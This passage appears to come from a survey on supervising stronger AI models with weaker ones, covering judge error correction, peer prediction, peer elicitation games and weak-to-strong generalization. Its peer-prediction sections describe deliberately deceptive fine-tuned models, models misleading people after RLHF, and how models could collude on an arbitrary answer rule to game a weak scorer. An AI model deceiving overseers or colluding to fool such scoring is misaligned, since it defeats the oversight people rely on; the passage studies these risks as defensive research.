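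The correction is also more useful for comparing models than for training them. In the example, it lowers a model's average score by 9 points but doesn't identify which answers the judge graded wrongly. A common kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average, so subtracting 9 points from every reward would not change the training.

### When the correction makes a comparison worse

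Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to measure a judge's error rates once and apply them to every model. Suppose the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, accepts 66% of a new model's answers. The model's accuracy should then be (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%. The denominator is Youden's J, which the corrected scoring rule also divides by. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

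*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing error rates can fail badly. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows what a developer would have concluded from two larger judges.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
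|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |

The judges' raw verdicts ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction made the error two to three times larger. The corrected 95% confidence intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate labels for each model recovered the correct order but exaggerated the gap. Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model first and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

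Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more accurate estimates from few labels by accepting a small bias in exchange for less random variation. Their method estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a range that the labeled answers make plausible. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

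If squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, those gains are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more labels. The limit of two covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't strictly apply here, but the gains are still modest. The judges in the main experiments were also far larger than the models they graded (for example, Llama-3.3-70B judged Alpaca-7B), so these results don't show how well the method works when the judge is the weaker model.

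### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

All these methods require the judge to decide whether an answer is right, which a weak judge may be unable to do. In peer prediction, the judge has the easier task of predicting one model's answer from another's. If both models have information about the same truth, one's answer should help predict the other's, so a weak model can score answers by making these predictions instead of judging correctness.

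*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* applies this idea to language models. Several models answer the same question. To grade answer Aₛ, the scorer estimates the probability of another model's answer Aₜ with and without having read Aₛ. The score is

Σ [ln P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln P(Aₜ)],

summed over the other models' answers. If reading Aₛ raises the probability of another answer from 20% to 50%, it earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the probability falls to 10%, it loses 0.69. This is the same pointwise mutual information that measured a token's connection to the solution in self-distillation, now applied to two models' answers.

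In the experiments, the scorer first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, which show how the answers relate. It then computes the probability of the exact words of the other model's new answer. The answers include the reasoning, so most of the score depends on the explanation rather than the final result.

The theory treats each model's honest answer as private information. Like the self-resolving market, it assumes a common prior, here over every combination of honest answers. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, because the scorer's predictions assume honest answers and a false one makes them worse on average. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score, because the expected score for honest answers equals the mutual information between them, and changing an answer by a fixed rule cannot add information about another model's honest answer.

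Other equilibria can score as well as the honest one. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the scorer took this into account, the answers would contain the same information and so earn the same scores.

A further theorem partly relaxes the assumption of a common prior. If many models and many scorers are all drawn from the same population, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, so a model that lies while the others are honest can gain only a little. This is because a lie designed for one scorer's opinions will not work well on a large and varied group.

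### Training with a very small scorer

The researchers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then used peer prediction to choose better and worse answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was instructed to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM-135M, had only 135 million parameters. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost. This worked better than training on an ordinary judge's verdicts, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

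The questions came from existing tests in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the result. But three of the four copies were honest, so the deceptive copy was always in the minority. The experiment also restored abilities that the model had before the fine-tuning, so it does not show that such a small scorer could teach a model something new.

Another experiment compared honest and deceptive copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters, using scorers with 0.135 to 7 billion. Ordinary judges did worse than chance at recognizing honesty when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction recognized honesty better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the graded model was more than 100 times larger than the scorer. The pattern also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead people through reinforcement learning from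 human feedback, rather than from an instruction to lie.

The researchers explain this by comparing the scorer to a juror. A weak juror depends on the witness more than a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone. Honest testimony therefore helps a weak juror more and misleading testimony does more harm, and both effects widen the difference in scores.

Recognizing deception is not the same as recognizing correct answers. The researchers also measured the correlation between scores and correctness for models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

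| Size of scorer or judge, in parameters | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers point out that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative correlations. A 7-billion-parameter scorer tended to give correct answers lower scores than wrong ones. A developer with a judge that size would do better to ask it directly, unless the graded model is likely to deceive it.

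The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in both biology and mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### Shared errors and coordinated answers

Suppose every model but one believes a common misconception, and the scorer initially gives another model a 60% chance of answering "yes", the wrong answer. If the model being graded says "yes", the scorer raises this to 90%, for a score of 0.41. If it says "no", the scorer lowers this to 20%, for a score of −1.10, so the only model that answers correctly gets the lowest score. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it is about whether models report what they believe, not whether their beliefs are true.

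The researchers argue that a better-informed model can still do well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A long answer could give the correct result and also explain the common mistake. This helps only if the scorer understands the explanation well enough to predict the mistake. Otherwise, a model that knows about the mistake scores higher by repeating it.

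Models can score even higher by coordinating on a rule whose answer varies with the question. If they always answer "yes", the scorer soon predicts this without reading anything, and they score zero, much as repeating a forecast earns nothing in a self-resolving market. Suppose honest models are right 80% of the time, independently, on questions whose answers are equally often "yes" and "no". They agree 68% of the time and score an average of 0.07 for each other model's answer. If they all answered "yes" when a question had an even number of words and "no" otherwise, they would always agree, and a scorer that didn't notice the rule would give them an average of 0.69 instead of 0.07.

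The theorem excludes this strategy by assuming that a model's report depends only on its own honest answer. In practice, a weak scorer is the least likely to notice the strategy. Copies of one model trained together could also learn it, for the same reason that they could all learn to exaggerate in a self-resolving market.

The published tests cover a milder case, in which several of four models were told to deceive but had no way to agree on a particular lie. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers outscored honest ones whenever at least two of the four models were deceptive. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Even then, a deceptive model that switched to honesty on its own generally raised its score. The researchers say that protecting against collusion is an unsolved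 problem.

### Paying judges for informative agreement

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to the judges instead of the models that write the answers. Three 7-billion-parameter models each label a fourth model's answers right or wrong. A program compares each pair of judges on two batches of questions. For each batch, it multiplies the number of answers both call right by the number both call wrong, then subtracts the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The reward is the product of the two batch results.

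If two judges agree on two right and two wrong answers in each batch of four, each batch's result is 2 × 2 = 4 and the payment is 4 × 4 = 16. A judge that calls every answer right earns nothing, because there are no answers that both judges call wrong and none that only this judge calls wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest labeling earns a judge the highest expected payment whatever strategy the other judges use, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. But reversing every label earns the same payment, because it changes the sign of both results and leaves their product the same. The method therefore keeps each judge close to its starting behavior, on the assumption that this behavior is truthful.

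The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is known. Chen and colleagues consider this natural because the judges run separately, but separate judges can still share misconceptions. Two of the three judges, and the model that wrote the answers, were Qwen models or derived from them. If the judges all labeled answers by length, the payment formula would count their agreement as information about the truth.

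The method adjusts the judges' label probabilities over repeated rounds, so it needs no fine-tuning. With it, the judges' majority vote reached 87.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative method. Much of the gain came from the two weaker judges, which rose from below 60% to about 86%. The strongest judge rose from 82.9% to 85.0%. On the much harder GPQA, the majority vote scored 22.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best alternative, but this is below the 25% expected from guessing.

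## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A weak model can also write the labels that a stronger model learns from. Training then rewards the strong model for reproducing those labels, including the wrong ones. If the labels are probabilities and the score is the cross-entropy, the strong model scores best by giving the weak model's probability on every question, whatever it would otherwise have said. Perfectly optimizing this score would therefore make it copy the weaker model. In practice, the strong model is often more accurate than the labels it was trained on, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

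### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models to stand in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new questions.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
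3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy, the ceiling, shows what the student could have achieved with perfect labels.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In a test on photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image-recognition network that labeled 56.6% of the photos correctly. A student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 percentage points, or 42%. A higher share doesn't always mean a better model, since a less capable student recovered 58% but reached only 60.7% accuracy because its ceiling was 63.7%. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that perfectly imitates its supervisor, including its mistakes, recovers nothing.

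### Results by type of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for their main experiments. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Larger share |
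| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 40% when the two models were closer in size | Smaller share |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Little change |

The poor result on preferences matters most for training chatbots, because a reward model's task is to predict preferences. If a supervisor predicts 60% of preferences correctly and the ceiling is 75%, a reward model that recovers 10% of the gap predicts 61.5% correctly. Burns and colleagues left open why this task went so much worse than the language questions. They raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people preferred.

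Training in several small steps helped on chess puzzles. The supervisor labeled puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labeled puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the student. The same approach helped little on language questions and not at all on preferences.

### Signs that students copy errors

With unlimited data and enough flexibility, a student would copy its supervisor exactly. Training usually stops long before then, but Burns and colleagues saw students moving toward this. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the most accurate point, which can't be found without correct answers, would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language questions and 5 on preferences.

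Agreement between the two models can also show that the student has learned some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A student that is always right would agree with it 70% of the time. If the two agree on 80% of questions, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10%, because they can both be right on at most 70%. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of its errors.

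Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. If the score alone determined how much a student imitates, we would expect larger students to repeat more of them.

### Why a student can beat its labels

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining, so the labels only have to show it which task to perform. It may learn to tell whether an answer is correct more easily than it learns to predict which questions a particular small model gets wrong. The language models' pretraining text may also have included similar questions with answers, which would inflate the results. Such overlap can't explain the result on photographs, because those students had no labeled images in their pretraining data.

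*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes how a student can correct errors in the labels it is trained on. Suppose a supervisor can recognize a dog by its face but not by its tail. It correctly labels photos that show both, and guesses when only the tail is visible. A student that can use both features learns about tails from the photos that show both, so it can correctly label photos that show only a tail. For a simplified version of this task, Oh and colleagues prove that a student with enough data can reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they continued training until the student matched every label, its error rate on new examples rose to nearly the supervisor's level.

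The kind of label errors matters as much as their number. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong at random. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", 70% have the label "yes", and the student can't predict which ones don't. It therefore gets its best cross-entropy score by reporting a 0.7 probability of "yes" for each of these questions and 0.3 for the others. Rounding these probabilities gives the right answer every time, even though only 70% of the labels are right.

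The student is still miscalibrated, because it reports 70% confidence on questions it always gets right. The earlier correction for known error rates would fix this if the developer knew that 30% of the labels were wrong. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves more generally that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit the student's.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on exactly the longest 30% of questions. These errors follow a rule, so a student that learns the rule matches every label and is right only 70% of the time. Burns and colleagues compared several error patterns, each with the same number of wrong labels. Students quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, but with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training. The same difference appeared in training with majority votes.

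Another of their experiments made imitation as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's verdict to the end of each question and asking the student what it thought. The student could match every label by repeating the verdict. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The labels and the score were the same as before, so the score had not prevented imitation in the earlier experiments. The students had copied only some of the errors because the errors were hard to learn.

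The experiments may be too optimistic about human supervision, because a language model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than at predicting a small model's.

### Misleading patterns in the labels

Supervisors often learn rules that work on most of their training examples but not on the rest. Cows usually appear in photos of pastures and camels in photos of deserts, so a supervisor may label animals partly by the background. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyze how this affects a student that separates the animal from the background better than its supervisor does.

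With enough labels, the student outperforms the supervisor if unusual photos, such as cows on a beach, make up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the photos it labels for the student. If the shares differ, the student may fail to outperform the supervisor even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

Liu and colleagues propose training the student as usual, then training it again only on the examples where it is most confident. The second round uses a score that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The developer doesn't need to know which photos are unusual. When the two shares were far apart, the method consistently improved accuracy across ten supervisor-student pairs.

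### Limited data can replace a stronger student

Most explanations of how a student can outperform its supervisor give the student an advantage, such as better features or a training method that stops early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that the student can do so without any advantage. In their first model, the student and supervisor are both linear, use the same features, and train by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student sees only questions the supervisor has labeled.

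The student has more adjustable weights than labels, so the labels don't determine all of the weights. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the labels, which produces an incomplete copy of the supervisor. The copy is better than the original if it leaves out more of the supervisor's noise than of its useful knowledge. The student misses too much of that knowledge if it has too few labels, and it also reproduces the noise if it has too many. Depending on the noise and on how the inputs vary, the student may outperform the supervisor over one range of label counts, over two separate ranges, or whenever it has fewer labels than weights.

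In the second model, the student has more features than the supervisor. Either the number of labels or the number of features can then limit how much noise the student copies. When the number of features sets the limit, more labels help.

These results are about simple models, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Beyond some point, adding labels from a weaker teacher removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable.

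### Giving weight to the student's own answer

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a confidence term to the training score. For a yes-or-no question, the student trains toward

(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own probability, rounded to 0 or 1).

The weight α on the student's own answer starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training moves the student's probability toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the student's "yes" counts as 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes".

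Because the reference now includes the student's own answers, this method has some of the risk of collapse seen in training on majority votes. To guard against this, the program sets the rounding threshold so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as "yes". This requires knowing roughly what share of the correct answers are "yes", and it works only for questions with a few possible answers.

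With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors, and in a few cases they agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor's labels. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than with ordinary training. The term also helped little when the question included the supervisor's verdict, where the average share recovered was only about 5%.

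The confidence term can help the student choose the right answer, but it doesn't reward the student for reporting its actual confidence. In the example, the target is 0.825 whether the student's own probability is 0.55 or 0.99, provided both are above the threshold.

It can also reinforce a wrong answer, because it gives the student's own answer the same weight on every question. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If this estimate is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. They tested the method with GPT-2 as the supervisor and Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, as the student.

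| Accuracy | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7% | 64.9% | 67.2% |
| Student, ordinary training | 77.9% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| Student, confidence term | 82.2% | 62.2% | 73.4% |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3% | 68.6% | 75.1% |
| Ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, the confidence term left the student less accurate than its supervisor. With a more accurate supervisor (78.9%), the term raised the student's accuracy there from 80.9% to 82.5%, so its value depends on the pair of models. Selective labels did best in every column, but they had an advantage because the student learned to judge its own knowledge from other sets of questions with correct answers, which the other methods did not use.

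### How disagreement relates to improvement

All these methods make it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree.

Suppose a supervisor estimates how long a repair takes, and the true answer is always 10 hours. The supervisor's estimate is 14 hours when a customer's question is long and 8 when it is short, and half the questions are long. The student gives the same estimate regardless of length, so its best fit to these labels is 11. The supervisor's average squared error is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, and the student's is 1. The average squared disagreement between them is 9, which equals the reduction in error.

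For the general case, let t, w and s be the true answer, the supervisor's answer and the student's answer, and let E be the average over all questions. The student chooses s to make E[(s − w)²] as small as possible among the functions it can learn. The proof assumes that the truth is one of these functions and that the set of functions is convex, meaning that the student can also learn any weighted average of two functions in it. It could therefore move a small fraction λ of the way from s to t. Since s already fits the labels best, this can't improve the fit:

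E[(s + λ(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²].

Expanding the square, canceling and dividing by λ gives

2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λE[(t − s)²] ≥ 0.

This holds however small λ is, so E[(t − s)(s − w)] can't be negative. Now write t − w as (t − s) + (s − w) and square it:

E[(t − w)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)].

Dropping the last term, which is zero or positive, leaves

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement.

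Convexity holds when the developer trains only a model's final linear layer to predict a number, but it generally fails when training changes the whole network. Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement closely matched the disagreement in simulations and in tests on predicting molecular properties such as solubility.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth is just as important. If repairs really took 14 hours for long questions and 8 for short ones, the supervisor would be perfect. The student would still predict 11, so the disagreement of 9 would be accuracy lost. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in their simulations, so that the better one did the labeling, the disagreement matched the accuracy lost.

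*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to Bregman divergences, and so to cross-entropy. The student has to minimize reverse KL instead of the usual forward KL. Its cross-entropy against the truth is then lower than the supervisor's by at least KL(s‖w), where s is the student's predictions and w is the supervisor's. The guarantee also requires a convex set of models, which ordinary classifiers don't form, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of up to 100 classifiers. This makes the guarantee approximately true.

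If the student can represent the supervisor exactly, it becomes a copy, so it neither disagrees with the supervisor nor improves on it. On real language and image tasks, students that disagreed more with their supervisors improved more, but the improvement was consistently smaller than the disagreement. One important reason was that the students could not represent the truth exactly.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

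In the repair example, a second supervisor might label long questions 13 hours and short ones 11 hours. This supervisor is more accurate than the first but produces a less accurate student.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for long and short questions | 14 and 8 | 13 and 11 |
| Supervisor's average squared error | 10 | 5 |
| Student's estimate | 11 | 12 |
| Student's squared error | 1 | 4 |

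Supervisor A's errors are larger, but they mostly depend on the length of the question, which the student ignores. Supervisor B's errors are mostly the same for all questions, so the student learns them. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's value depends on the part of its error that remains after the student has learned from the labels. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Their theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, as when a developer trains only the final layer, but not fine-tuning a whole language model.

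A developer can't identify the better supervisor from unlabeled questions alone, however many there are. In the repair example, A's student answers 11 hours and B's answers 12. A's student is more accurate if the true average is below 11.5 hours, and B's is more accurate if it is above, but the supervisors and students give the same answers in both cases. Li and Cai construct a similar case in which a student does better than its supervisor in one possible world and worse in another, although the unlabeled data are identical in both.

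A small number of correct answers can be enough to choose between the candidate students. The number needed depends on how much the candidates differ in ways that the unlabeled data can't resolve, not on the size of the student model. With two supervisors, at most one quantity is missing. Here, that quantity is the average repair time, which the developer can estimate by timing a random sample of repairs.
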